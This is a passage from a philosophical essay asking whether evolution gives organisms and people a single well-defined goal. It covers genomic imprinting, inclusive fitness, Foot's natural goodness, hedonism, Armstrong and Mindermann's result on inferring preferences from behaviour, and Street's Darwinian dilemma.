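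Okasha describes an ant infected with a parasite called the lancet liver fluke. By day the ant looks for food like any other. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs this to happen to complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did was for its own benefit would not understand why it climbs.

An animal's own genes can also conflict with each other. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys all sperm carrying a Y. These males have far fewer sperm, but every surviving sperm carries the variant. If an ordinary male fathers 40 young and passes his X chromosome to 20 of them, while a male with the variant fathers only 30 but passes it to all 30, the variant will spread even though it harms the fly.

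Okasha regards such cases as exceptions. Organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflicts among their genes, such as the normally fair division of chromosomes among sperm and eggs, so the metaphor usually captures something real. Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that unity comes in degrees. Taken literally, Okasha's condition would rule out nearly every organism, because almost all have some genetic conflict. People also have many conflicting aims, and we still call them agents. In a later paper, Okasha requires only near enough unity, which answers the objection but makes the condition much less useful for deciding what counts as an agent. It is more useful for judging how far to trust the metaphor in a particular case. The metaphor works well for starvation, which destroys all of an animal's genes together, and badly for growth in the womb.

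### Genes with opposed interests

The biologist David Haig argued that selection favours different effects in the genes a fetus inherits from its mother and those it inherits from its father, because the mother's later children may have a different father. *Genomic Imprinting of Grb10* explains that, in mammals, any other child of the same mother has a 50 per cent chance of carrying a copy of a gene the fetus inherited from her, but a lower chance for a gene from the father. Selection therefore favours paternal genes that make the fetus take more from the mother.

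An example with invented numbers shows the size of the disagreement. Each extra unit of food the fetus takes from its mother means that she will raise 0.1 fewer young later, and half of those young would have had the same father as the fetus. The first unit raises the fetus's chance of survival by 12 percentage points, and the next five add 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 points.

| Genes | Smallest gain in survival that makes another unit worth taking | Units favoured |
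|---|---|---|
| The mother's own | 0.1 | 1 |
| The fetus's, inherited from its mother | 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 | 3 |
| The fetus's, inherited from its father | 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025 | 5 |

The mother's genes favour giving the fetus less food than the fetus's own genes do, because she is equally related to all her children. No single amount of food is best for all the genes involved, even those within the fetus.

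Haig used this to explain *genomic imprinting*, in which a gene is active or silent depending on which parent it came from. If the two copies of a growth gene together extract four units, for example, selection favours maternal copies that produce less and paternal copies that produce more, until the maternal copy produces nothing and the paternal copy alone extracts five units. *Retrotransposon gag-like 1 (RTL1) and the molecular evolution of self-targeting imprinted microRNAs* describes models in which one copy also falls completely silent.

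The best-known example is the gene *Igf2*, which promotes growth. According to *The imprinted Igf2-Igf2r axis*, mice are stunted if they lack their father's copy but normal if they lack their mother's. The gene *Igf2r* counteracts *Igf2* and is active mainly when it comes from the mother. *The role and interaction of imprinted genes in human fetal growth* reports that mice without *Igf2r* grow too large. *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism* describes an experiment that removed *Igf2* only from the placental cells that send hormones to the mother. The mother mice then did not develop the insulin resistance that normally leaves more sugar for the fetus, and the young were small and had low blood sugar.

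These results fit Haig's theory well, though the last one mainly shows that the fetus can influence its mother, which other theories also allow. In one rival theory, imprinting evolved because it helps the traits of mother and offspring work together. *Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals* calls Haig's the most widely accepted and best supported explanation.

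The biologist Robert Trivers has extended the idea to the mind: "we literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Haig has suggested something similar, but this extension is much more speculative. Someone can be torn between staying in bed and going to work without any conflict among her genes. Hunger and thirst also compete for an animal's attention, although both help all its genes survive.

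### What selection maximises, if anything

Even where an organism's genes share an interest, biologists disagree about whether selection leads it to maximise any single quantity. The usual candidate is inclusive fitness. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that selection can favour a gene for helping relatives when

rb − c > 0,

where *c* is what the helper loses in offspring, *b* is what the relative gains and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so help that costs the helper one child pays off if it gives a sister more than two.

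Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, quotes the best-known critics, Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson, who deny that evolution generally maximises inclusive fitness or anything else. One of their reasons is that the success of a trait often depends on how common it is. Among side-blotched lizards in California, for example, males with orange throats take females from blue-throated males, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones, and blue-throated males guard their mates well against the yellow ones. Each type becomes common in turn, until the population is back where it started. No score for the whole population can have risen at every step, because it would also be back at its original value.

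In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) argues that both sides are partly right. Calculating an individual's inclusive fitness means dividing everybody's offspring among the individuals whose behaviour produced them. This works only if the effects of behaviour simply add up, and often they don't. For example, an animal that gives an alarm call reveals where it is, so it may benefit less from the alarm calls of others.

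The problem almost disappears if evolution happens in very small steps. If a mutation makes an animal 1 per cent more likely to call, and its neighbour has the same mutation, the interaction between the two changes is on the order of 1 per cent of 1 per cent. Birch concludes that inclusive fitness is a good criterion for whether a small change is an improvement. This doesn't mean that selection will keep producing improvements, or that organisms ever reach the best possible design.

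Many defenders accept much of this. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) adopt Birch's solution and argue that biologists could hardly study social behaviour without inclusive fitness. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) replies to Okasha that theory identifies the individual as the agent and inclusive fitness as its goal, without predicting that any trait is perfect. Gardner compares this idea with other useful fictions in science, such as perfectly straight lines.

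The latest dispute is about which offspring to count towards an individual's inclusive fitness. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions proposed a replacement for the standard method in 2019, partly because of termites. A termite queen can't reproduce without workers. If all the offspring she has with their help are credited to the workers, her inclusive fitness seems to be zero, and selection should never favour becoming a queen. Fromhage and Jennions's "folk inclusive fitness" therefore counts all of an individual's own offspring, plus the individual's effect on relatives.

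Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, answer that Hamilton's method removes only help that differs from the population norm, so the queen keeps her offspring. They also object that the new measure, folk inclusive fitness, counts some help twice. Suppose a gene makes animals give up two offspring so that their full siblings have three more between them. The correct result is ½ × 3 − 2 = −0.5, so the gene should disappear. Folk inclusive fitness adds the help that the animal gets from its equally generous siblings, another ½ × 3, which raises the result to +1. Fromhage and Jennions avoid the error by asking what would change if only this animal stopped helping, which gives −0.5 again. Wild and West reasonably conclude that in such cases the new measure just reduces to the old one.

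Every side of this dispute uses "goal" to mean a quantity that helps biologists predict which traits will spread. That quantity is a poor candidate for a fixed target. If Birch is right, biologists can use inclusive fitness to judge whether a slightly different design would do better than the present one in the same surroundings, but it doesn't describe a final state that organisms are meant to reach.

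### Whether function sets a standard

A heart that can't pump blood is a bad heart, whatever anyone thinks of it. If facts about living things can include standards like this, perhaps there is also a standard for how to live as a human being. The philosopher Philippa Foot made the best-known modern case for this in *Natural Goodness* (2001), drawing on Michael Thompson's work.

Thompson begins with ordinary statements about natural history, for example that warblers in New Hampshire fly south at the end of summer. Woodford explains that this statement describes how warblers live and is not a statistic, so it could be true even if most warblers died before they left. Anyone who knows this can see that something has gone wrong with a warbler that stays behind and starves. Foot likewise judges that something is wrong with a wolf that shares the kill without joining the hunt, because wolves live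 by hunting together. Human beings also depend on one another, and they can do so only if most of them keep promises and help those in need. Foot concludes that a person who sees no reason to do these things has a defect in the same sense as the wolf does.

This theory is attractive because it explains how a value judgement can be true without depending on anyone's wishes, and because it uses reasoning that doctors and vets rely on every day. It doesn't make reproduction a duty, though. Foot thinks that being unable to have children is a defect in a human, but that choosing not to have them need not be, because the human good includes much more than the good of a plant or an animal. Even in some animal species, individuals without offspring are a normal part of how the species lives. Most female Damaraland mole-rats, for example, never breed.

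Related evolutionary theories come closer to treating reproduction as a standard that organisms should meet. Some biologists hold that selection designs organisms to spread their genes. Woodford points out that if this is literally true, one can say what an organism *should* do as well as what it does, and anything that reduces its reproductive success is a failure.

Woodford resists this by denying that reproduction is the ultimate purpose of everything else. For Woodford, finding insects fully explains why warblers fly south. That is enough to explain the part migration plays in a warbler's life, but to explain why migration evolved, one also has to say that the birds that found insects left more young. Foot warned readers not to confuse her use of "function" with the one in evolutionary biology. The disagreement is about which of these two kinds of fact, if either, gives anyone a standard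 to live by.

A selected effect is a poor candidate for a goal that people have or should serve, because it is a fact about history. If biologists discovered that friendship between unrelated adults had never raised anyone's fitness and was only a by-product of affection for relatives, people would have just as much reason to visit a friend in hospital. A man who has a vasectomy wants to stop healthy organs from producing their selected effect, and the operation succeeds if it does so.

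We judge a corkscrew by how well it opens bottles because its maker intended it for that. Natural selection has no intentions, so the comparison doesn't show that people should be judged by how well they reproduce. And since even a good corkscrew gives someone who doesn't want wine no reason to open a bottle, being well suited to reproduction wouldn't by itself give a person a reason to reproduce.

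Evolved functions can also be harmful to the organism or wrong to serve. Some genetic variants raise fertility but shorten life. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. If human jealousy evolved partly because men who threatened their partners had more children, a violent husband's jealousy would be performing its evolved function, but his violence would still be wrong.

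Foot's defenders have a better reply to this than those who appeal to selected effects do. They can say that violence is no part of a good human life, because people live by reason and trust. But people have also lived by raiding and conquest, sometimes very successfully, so it isn't clear that an accurate natural history of our species would include the trust and leave out the raiding. If we have to know already which parts are good in order to choose between them, the standard doesn't come from biology. Foot's theory needs a way to describe human life that doesn't depend on this prior knowledge, and critics doubt that there is one.

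### Whether people rebel against their genes

The biologist Richard Dawkins takes almost the opposite view from those who treat function as a standard. *The Selfish Gene* (1976) describes organisms as machines built by their genes, but Dawkins ends the original edition by insisting that people can resist: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." His reason is that people can foresee the consequences of what they do. In a later edition, he adds that we rebel in a small way whenever we use contraception. Amadae reads the book as implying that neither animals nor humans can avoid the behaviour evolution programmed into them, which is hard to reconcile with that ending.

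The psychologist Keith Stanovich turned the idea into a theory of rationality in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which someone who wants to be frozen for several centuries builds a robot to protect his capsule while he sleeps. He can't foresee every danger, so he has to make the robot intelligent and give it general aims. The robot might then develop interests of its own that could conflict with keeping him safe. Stanovich thinks people stand in roughly the same relation to their genes as the robot does to the sleeper.

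Some human responses are on what Stanovich calls a short leash. They are fast, automatic reactions to particular situations, such as fear or a craving. Slower, analytic thinking is on a long leash, because it serves general aims and can work out new ways to achieve them. The two usually agree. When they conflict, Stanovich expects the automatic response to be more likely to serve the genes at the person's expense, and advises people to side with their own aims. But not every aim that reflection produces can be trusted, because ideas can also spread without benefiting the people who hold them. Stanovich therefore advises people to ask whether they want to have the desires they have, a test taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

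Most of this advice is good, but calling it "rebellion" misleadingly suggests that people who follow it are disobeying a ruler. The robot wrongs the sleeper in the capsule if it wanders off, because he wants to wake up. But genes don't want anything, so people don't wrong them by having no children.

Rebelling can also mean giving up a goal one used to have, but most people who use contraception never had the goal of spreading their genes. They wanted sex, and perhaps a child at some point, and contraception lets them have sex now and a child later or not at all. They still satisfy their desire for sex, and the wishes that keep a family small presumably evolved too.

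The word "rebellion" fits better where somebody has demanded children. A woman who grows up in a strict religious community may believe that she has a duty to raise a large family. If she later decides to have no children, she is rebelling against her parents and her church. An heir who refuses to continue a royal line is doing much the same.

Someone who resists a craving she wishes she didn't have is also in a real struggle with that craving, whether giving in would raise or lower her fitness. Overriding a drive on reflection isn't always wise, though. In Rayo and Robson's model, drives contain ancestral information that the individual lacks, so a person who overrode all of them would often do worse by her own standards. Stanovich's test is useful for identifying which desires a person endorses, but those desires may still conflict.

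## Whether human desires have one well-defined target

A woman may want to finish her degree, see more of her friends and have a baby soon, and on reflection she may endorse all three desires. She can't satisfy them all this year, but she could still have a single goal, because she might want each only as a means to something else. That goal is unlikely to be reproduction, since people who sought it above all would live very differently, but pleasure is a much better candidate.

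### Pleasure

*Psychological hedonism* is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in the 1780s that nature had placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". The view fits Tegmark's examples well. Someone who drinks diet soda gets the pleasure of sweetness without the displeasure of gaining weight, and couples who use contraception get the pleasure of sex without an unwanted pregnancy. If all behaviour worked like this, it would serve a common quantity, and Tegmark's sixth step would be false.

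In sermons published in the 1720s, Joseph Butler objected that the pleasure of getting something usually depends on already wanting it. A football fan enjoys her team's victory because she wanted the team to win, and someone who doesn't care about football gets no pleasure from it. David Hume added that people desire food, fame, revenge and the happiness of others, none of which is their own pleasure.

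Hedonists can reply that the fan's desire for victory may not be *basic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines a basic desire as one that a person has regardless of what she thinks satisfying it would lead to. The fan may want victory only because she expects to enjoy it. The philosopher Elliott Sober has pointed out that Butler's argument doesn't rule this out. Her desire for victory comes before the pleasure of victory, but an earlier desire for pleasure could have produced it.

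Hedonists can invent this kind of reply for any action, so hedonism risks becoming a theory that no observation could refute. If a soldier chooses a painful death to save her comrades, a hedonist can say that she expected a happy afterlife or wanted half a second of pride. If hedonists instead make more definite predictions, they face many apparent counterexamples, such as dying people who cling to life although they expect it to contain mostly pain.

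*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson 2016) reviews an evolutionary argument that Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made in *Unto Others* (1998). Selection could have motivated parents to look after their children by giving them an intrinsic desire for their children's welfare, or by making parents who want only pleasure enjoy helping their children. Sober and Wilson think that both designs were equally available to selection and would use about the same energy, because both need a brain with beliefs and desires. But the second, hedonistic design has an extra part that can fail. Suppose parents notice 95 per cent of the occasions when a child needs help. If they must also believe that helping will make them feel better, and they believe this 95 per cent of the time when they notice the need, they will help on only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of the occasions when a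 child needs it.

A parent who wanted only to feel better would have a reason to look for easier ways to do so than caring for the child. A father who can't bear his baby's crying could comfort the baby or walk out of earshot. If he cared only about his own distress, he would often do better to walk away.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objects that selection could have fixed the belief that helping feels good so firmly that no experience would shake it. Garson answers that a mutation could still stop the belief from developing, and that even a small difference in reliability can matter over many generations. The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that both designs were equally available. If pleasure and pain guided animals long before any animal could think about another's welfare, it may have been easier for selection to make parents enjoy caring for their young. The argument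 is therefore evidence against hedonism but doesn't refute it. But hedonists claim that pleasure is the only basic motive, so a parent who had both motives would prove them wrong.

Garson suggests that pleasure determines which basic desires last, even though those desires aren't for pleasure itself. A mother can want her son to recover for his own sake, but he thinks her desire would eventually fade if neither his recovery nor the thought of it ever gave her pleasure. Garson draws support from experiments in which the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson let rats drink sugar water and made them ill a few hours later. The rats kept seeking sugar water until they tasted it again. Then they felt sick at once and quickly lost interest.

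Garson admits that a traditional hedonist could explain this result too. Evidence that dopamine strengthens desires and causes pleasure separately would count against his own theory. If he is right, pleasure explains why a person's desires persist, much as fitness explains why the underlying mechanisms evolved. But people could still desire many different things, so pleasure wouldn't be the single target that Tegmark says people lack.

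Philosophers also disagree about whether pleasure is one thing. The pleasures of a hot bath, a good joke and a friend's success don't obviously feel alike. Some philosophers think they share a quality of pleasantness, just as toothache and grief share unpleasantness. Others define a pleasure as an experience that a person wants to be having while she has it. If the second view is right, saying that people seek pleasure comes close to saying that they seek experiences they want, which could be as varied as their other wants.

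### Many separate ends

In the 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that humans have many goals: "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." The "pure utility function" is a metaphor for fitness. Like Korb and Brumley, Yudkowsky thinks that animals followed rewards such as tasty food long before any of them could plan far ahead. Once our ancestors could plan, they used planning to get more of the same rewards.

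A creature with a single desire for fitness wouldn't need curiosity, because it would investigate once it knew that doing so often increases fitness. But Yudkowsky thinks producing such a creature would have required redesigning the whole brain at once, which an engineer might do but natural selection can't. People therefore want food, sex, status, music and knowledge for their own sake.

Psychologists have tried to list these motives. In 2010 Douglas Kenrick and colleagues proposed a new version of Abraham Maslow's pyramid of needs, with separate motives for bodily needs, self-protection, friendship, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and raising children. Their case rests partly on experiments in which different motives affected the same behaviour differently. For example, Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues (2006) found that people conformed more to a group's opinion after reading a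 frightening story, and that men conformed less after reading a romantic one. This is hard to explain if fear and romance are just different amounts of one motive. However, later attempts to repeat related experiments on romantic motives failed, so this evidence should be treated with some caution.

There is plenty of other evidence that people have several motives. In animals, for example, hunger, thirst and fear have separate effects. The number of motives depends on how finely one divides them, and "a thousand" is only a figure of speech. But people also compare these motives. In a survey of 27 societies, Ahra Ko and colleagues (2020) found that people generally rated caring for family and keeping a partner as more important than finding a new one. If people can weigh their motives against each other consistently enough, they can have many motives and still have one well-defined goal.

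### When several ends make one goal

Suppose Maria is choosing between three jobs and cares about two things, her pay and the time she has with her children in the evening. She wants both for their own sake, which is unusual for money but keeps the arithmetic simple. If an hour with her children is worth €30 to her, she can score each job by adding €30 to its daily pay for each hour it leaves her with them.

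| Job | Hours with her children | Daily pay | Score at €30 an hour | Score at €20 an hour | Score at €60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | €100 | 220 | 180 | 340 |
| B | 2 | €150 | 210 | 190 | 270 |
| C | 1 | €200 | 230 | 220 | 260 |

If an hour is worth €30 to Maria, she should take job C. Her two ends together form one utility function, which ranks all jobs of this kind. The score only records how much of one end she would give up for the other, and isn't a third thing she wants. The rate can vary, so that an hour is worth more to her when she has few of them, as long as there is a definite rate for each case. Tegmark's observation that people follow a "hodgepodge" of feelings is therefore not enough to support his conclusion.

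Conflict between ends isn't enough to show that desires lack a well-defined target either. Maria will miss her children if she takes job C, and she may feel torn for years, but it is still the best job by her own standards. Conflict may also be less common than people tend to assume. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults beepers for a week, collected 7,827 reports of desires, and concluded that most everyday desires cause little trouble.

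Maria's goal stops being well defined if nothing about her settles what an hour is worth to her. Suppose any figure from €20 to €60 fits her values equally well. At €20 job C is the best and A the worst, and at €60 the order reverses, so her values don't rank any two of these jobs. The jobs aren't exactly equal for her either. If A and C were tied, an extra €5 a day for A would make her prefer it, but here she would still be undecided.

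Even then, Maria still has goals. If someone offered her a fourth job with three hours and €90, she would know it was worse than A, because it gives her less of both. Someone with no goals at all would be indifferent to what their choices led to, and hardly anyone is.

Tegmark's conclusion is therefore most plausible as a claim that people's ends lack a complete ranking. This is difficult to test. If a person's choices never contradict one another, economists can describe them with a single utility function. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014) gave more than a thousand Dutch adults 25 decisions about dividing money between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Most people were fairly consistent. On average, the researchers would have had to shrink the budgets by about 12 per cent to remove the contradictions. But the choices involved only money, so nobody had to weigh it against time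 with their children. Such experiments can also hide gaps in a ranking, because people have to choose even when their values don't determine a choice.

Choices that depend on the available options seem to support Tegmark, but they can be consistent. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, a guest would rather have no cashews, but eats them once the bowl is in front of him. He contradicts himself only if refusing cashews he can see is the same outcome as having none in the room. If the two are different outcomes, he can consistently rank having none in the room first, eating them second and refusing them last, as he does in the model.

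We can take this too far. If someone picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, we could say she values tea-on-Monday and coffee-on-Tuesday. With enough distinctions like this, any behaviour will maximise some utility function, so having one would no longer mean having a well-defined goal. We need an independent reason for each distinction. We have one for the cashews, because resisting temptation is unpleasant and people put the bowl away to avoid it.

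The separation of wanting and liking supports Tegmark's claim more strongly, because it can give one person two different rankings. A patient who develops an urge to gamble while taking a dopamine drug may want to gamble more than she wants dinner with her family, yet enjoy the dinner more. Even if each ranking were complete, we would still have to decide which one describes her goal. She may also endorse neither. If Tegmark's claim is strictly about behaviour, wanting is the obvious choice, since it drives what she does. But most people would not call gambling her goal if she was asking her doctor to help her stop. How much this matters for healthy people depends on how often their wanting and liking diverge, which researchers don't yet know.

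### What a drive is about

The desires discussed so far each have a clear object, such as pay or time with one's children. The drives behind people's desires may not have one. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the simpler case of a frog that snaps at almost any small, dark, moving object, including a lead pellet. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres from the frog's eye that respond strongly to such objects. If activity in these fibres represents a fly, or food, a frog that snaps at a pellet has misperceived it. If the activity represents only something small, dark and moving, the frog has seen the pellet correctly but responded wrongly.

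Many philosophers answer with *teleosemantics*, the view that what a signal represents depends on what selection favoured the signalling mechanism for. (The norm involved is purely descriptive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, so it doesn't imply that the frog ought to represent things correctly.) But where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies or other insects, and insects were food. All of these facts help to explain why the mechanism spread. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection therefore can't determine whether the signal represents a small dark moving thing, a fly, an insect or food.

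Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, divides the problem into two parts, using the example of a dragonfly. Certain nerve cells in the dragonfly fire when a small target moves across its view, and it then catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. The first part is where to stop along the chain of causes. A mosquito casts a pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye, which makes the cells fire, so the cells could represent either the light or the mosquito. The second part is which property of the mosquito the cells represent. It is black, small, nutritious and not poisonous, and dragonflies benefited from several of these properties.

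Ruth Millikan's solution is to look at what the rest of the animal needs to use the signal successfully. A frog's stomach needs food, and a pattern of light won't fill it, so the signal represents food. Artiga agrees that this rules out the light. But the frog also needs its prey to be small enough to swallow and free of poison, and Millikan's method doesn't clearly exclude these conditions from what the signal represents. Karen Neander looks instead at what the cells respond to, and concludes that they represent something small, dark and moving, so on her account the frog isn't making a mistake when it responds to the pellet.

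Artiga believes that a better version of teleosemantics can give a definite answer. The philosopher Frances Egan is more sceptical. She comments in the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no available theory of this kind picks out content as precise as we usually assume mental content to be.

Sexual desire raises the same problem, except that the chain runs forward, from arousal to intercourse, conception, birth and eventually grandchildren. Every stage helps to explain why the drive evolved. The choice of which stage to call the target matters because different choices imply different things about what would satisfy the drive.

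| Possible object of the drive | Sex with contraception | Solitary sex | Conception by IVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| Intercourse with a partner | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| A sensation | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |

Reproduction is the least plausible of the three. A man who wants to go to a restaurant normally stops wanting to go there when he learns that it is closed. If sexual desire were a desire for children, learning that his partner was on the pill should have a similar effect. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Willpower, Human and Machine* that knowing why his sex drive evolved doesn't make him want to reproduce instead.

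It is harder to say whether the sex drive aims at intercourse or at a sensation. Most people want a partner even though they could produce much of the sensation alone, and selection would have favoured this, because anyone fully satisfied by solitary sex would have left few descendants. But people also use pornography, and for some of them it is enough. There may be no further fact about which of the two the drive is for. There was even less selection pressure for the drive to distinguish intercourse from conception, since nothing reliably separated them until recently. A drive can have an indefinite object for thousands of generations without causing trouble, and the problem appears when modern inventions let people have the sensation without intercourse, or intercourse without conception.

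A person's desires can be definite even when it's unclear what her drives represent. A couple who have been trying to conceive for two years want a child, and they know that another month of sex without a pregnancy isn't what they want. Unlike frogs, people can describe their aims, draw distinctions and change their minds when they learn something. Uncertainty about what a drive represents is therefore weaker evidence about a person's goals than about the drive's target.

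### Telling goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we can't infer people's goals from their behaviour without further assumptions, however long we watch them, because people make mistakes. For example, a man who eats cake every evening could want cake more than he wants to be healthy, or he could behave the same way because he wants to be healthy but is bad at resisting cake.

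Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three things. The *policy* π is everything the person would do in every situation. The *reward function* R gives a value to each action in each situation, and so represents the person's goals. The *planner* p turns goals into behaviour, including all the person's biases and weaknesses. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner produces π whatever the goals are. So even complete knowledge of what the man would do in every possible situation does not rule out any goal. Someone who tried to help him on this basis could go badly wrong, because whatever they did, there would be some possible goal under which the loss was at least half the largest loss that any choice could cause.

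Scientists often face many theories that fit the same facts, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then describe three absurd explanations of the man's behaviour that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- He has no goals and just does what he does.
- He wants to do exactly what he does in every situation, and always succeeds.
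- He wants to avoid exactly what he does in every situation, and always makes the worst possible choice.

Each of these programs needs only a description of the man's behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation has to produce all the same behaviour and also specify which parts are mistakes and how large they are. If describing his behaviour takes 1,000 units of code, an absurd explanation might take 1,010 and a sensible one 1,200, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd one.

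Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. For any planner p, one can define a reversed planner, −p, which treats every goal as p would treat the opposite goal. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A man who wants to be healthy but often gives in to cake behaves exactly like a man who wants to be ill, succeeds when he eats cake, and often eats healthy food by mistake. In mathematical form, the second explanation is only two minus signs longer than the first, one reversing the man's goal and the other reversing how he chooses actions to pursue it.

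The result about opposites is nearly certain, but the claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that an account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but they would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

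Armstrong and Mindermann reject the idea that we can separate people's goals from their errors by working out what goal their biases served in the ancestral environment. The idea assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case". In the cake example, an evolutionary account would suggest that the man is right to eat the cake, since his ancestors benefited from sugar, but it wouldn't tell us whether he wants to be healthy.

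In everyday life, people judge each other's goals quite well and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. For instance, we assume that a man who says he regrets eating cake is probably sincere. These assumptions vary somewhat. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People even describe their own values differently when survey questions are in a different order.

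None of this proves that people lack definite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function, and show only that an observer can't find it from behaviour alone. But their result weakens one reason for believing in a single human goal, which is that people's behaviour seems to aim at one. It seems that way partly because observers have already decided which behaviour to count as a mistake.

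This matters in practice to Tegmark because he wants future machines to learn and adopt human goals. In *Friendly AI*, Tegmark (2017) imagines a machine that watches a firefighter save a baby from a burning building. From this alone, the machine couldn't tell whether she valued the baby's life or was just cold and wanted to get warm. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring goals from behaviour, and its proponents hope that many such observations would eventually reveal people's preferences. More observations would help with the firefighter, since they would presumably show that she doesn't run into burning buildings whenever she is cold. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the machine would also need assumptions about human error, and if Tegmark is right about human behaviour, there may be no complete set of preferences to find. In *Beyond Preferences in AI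 Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that people's values may have no common measure. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as those for a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

### Adopting a goal

People can decide to organise their lives around a goal, as well as discover what they already want. At work, many doctors care about saving lives, but they give it little thought at home. A doctor who makes this the goal of her life might choose her specialty by how many lives she could save, give away part of her salary and guard against losing her commitment as she gets older. She still gets hungry and likes praise, but she can use her goal to decide how much these desires should count.

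This is probably the best argument that some people do have a single goal. It doesn't assume that evolution gave them one, or that all their pleasures feel alike. It also explains why a person can keep a goal that no longer makes her happy. Someone may take up a cause because it brings friends and a sense of purpose, and stick to it when it brings neither.

Many people, however, never adopt a single overall goal and live reasonably well with several aims of limited scope. Those who do adopt one often describe it vaguely. A man who decides to make his own life as good as possible still has to choose between enjoying the next thirty years and giving up many pleasures for a small chance of living much longer. A woman who decides to do as much good as she can has to settle whether that means making people happy or giving them what they want, since the two can differ. Their goals aren't well defined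 until they make further decisions like these.

Other adopted goals are more like roles. A man who wants to be a good father wants to be patient, keep his promises and be there when his children need him. He doesn't usually try to maximise anything, and many different lives would meet his standard. Being a good father may be the most important thing in his life, but as long as he meets that standard, he makes most of his choices, such as where to live and what job to take, based on his other desires.

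An adopted goal also doesn't control all of a person's behaviour. Alexander describes willpower as a contest between a part of the mind that makes long-term plans and older instincts that often win, though he isn't sure how accurate this picture is. Sometimes the plans show what a person really wants and the instincts get in the way, as with a smoker who is desperate to quit. But a student who has planned since childhood to become a lawyer, and who keeps neglecting her law books to play the piano, may be wrong to think she should give up the piano rather than law.

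## What the evolutionary origin of feelings implies about what is good

Tegmark calls feelings the "ultimate authority" over what people do. Even if they are, people can still ask whether their feelings lead them to anything worth having. A student who gives up law for the piano may be following her strongest desire and still wonder whether she has chosen the better life. She may trust her judgement less when she learns that her ambition and affections come from a process that selected only for reproductive success.

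A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief or value loses support because its origin doesn't depend on whether it is correct. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, gives the example of cult members who disagree about why their leader is so great, then discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. The discovery leaves them with no reason to think he is great, though it doesn't prove that he is ordinary. If natural selection shaped everyone's values in a similar way, people may have no good reason to trust those values.

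### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street makes an argument of this kind against *realism about value* in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever attitudes people have, or would have after any amount of reflection. A realist about cruelty thinks cruelty would still be wrong even if everyone thought about it carefully and approved.

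Street's premise is that selection has strongly influenced what people value. In very different cultures, people tend to think that their own survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return a favour. Selection would explain this, since ancestors who welcomed their children's deaths would have left few descendants. Street doubts that people inherit a belief such as "one ought to help those who help you", but they could inherit a feeling that a favour calls for something in return, which chimpanzees also seem to have. People would have formed different beliefs if they had evolved different feelings. For example, if humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

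Realists then have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the truth about value. If there is no relation, Street argues, forming beliefs about value under these pressures is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It could arrive, but only by luck. Street lists six common judgements and their opposites. If exactly one of each pair were true, and selection had settled each pair as randomly as a coin toss, the chance that people had all six right would be 1 in 64. For twenty pairs it would be about one in a million. Real moral beliefs aren't independent coin tosses, but the calculation helps explain why Street thinks broad agreement with the truth would be an incredible coincidence.

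People can reflect on their values, and many have rejected beliefs their ancestors held. But Street argues that people can test a value judgement only against the facts and their other value judgements, and that selection influenced those judgements too.

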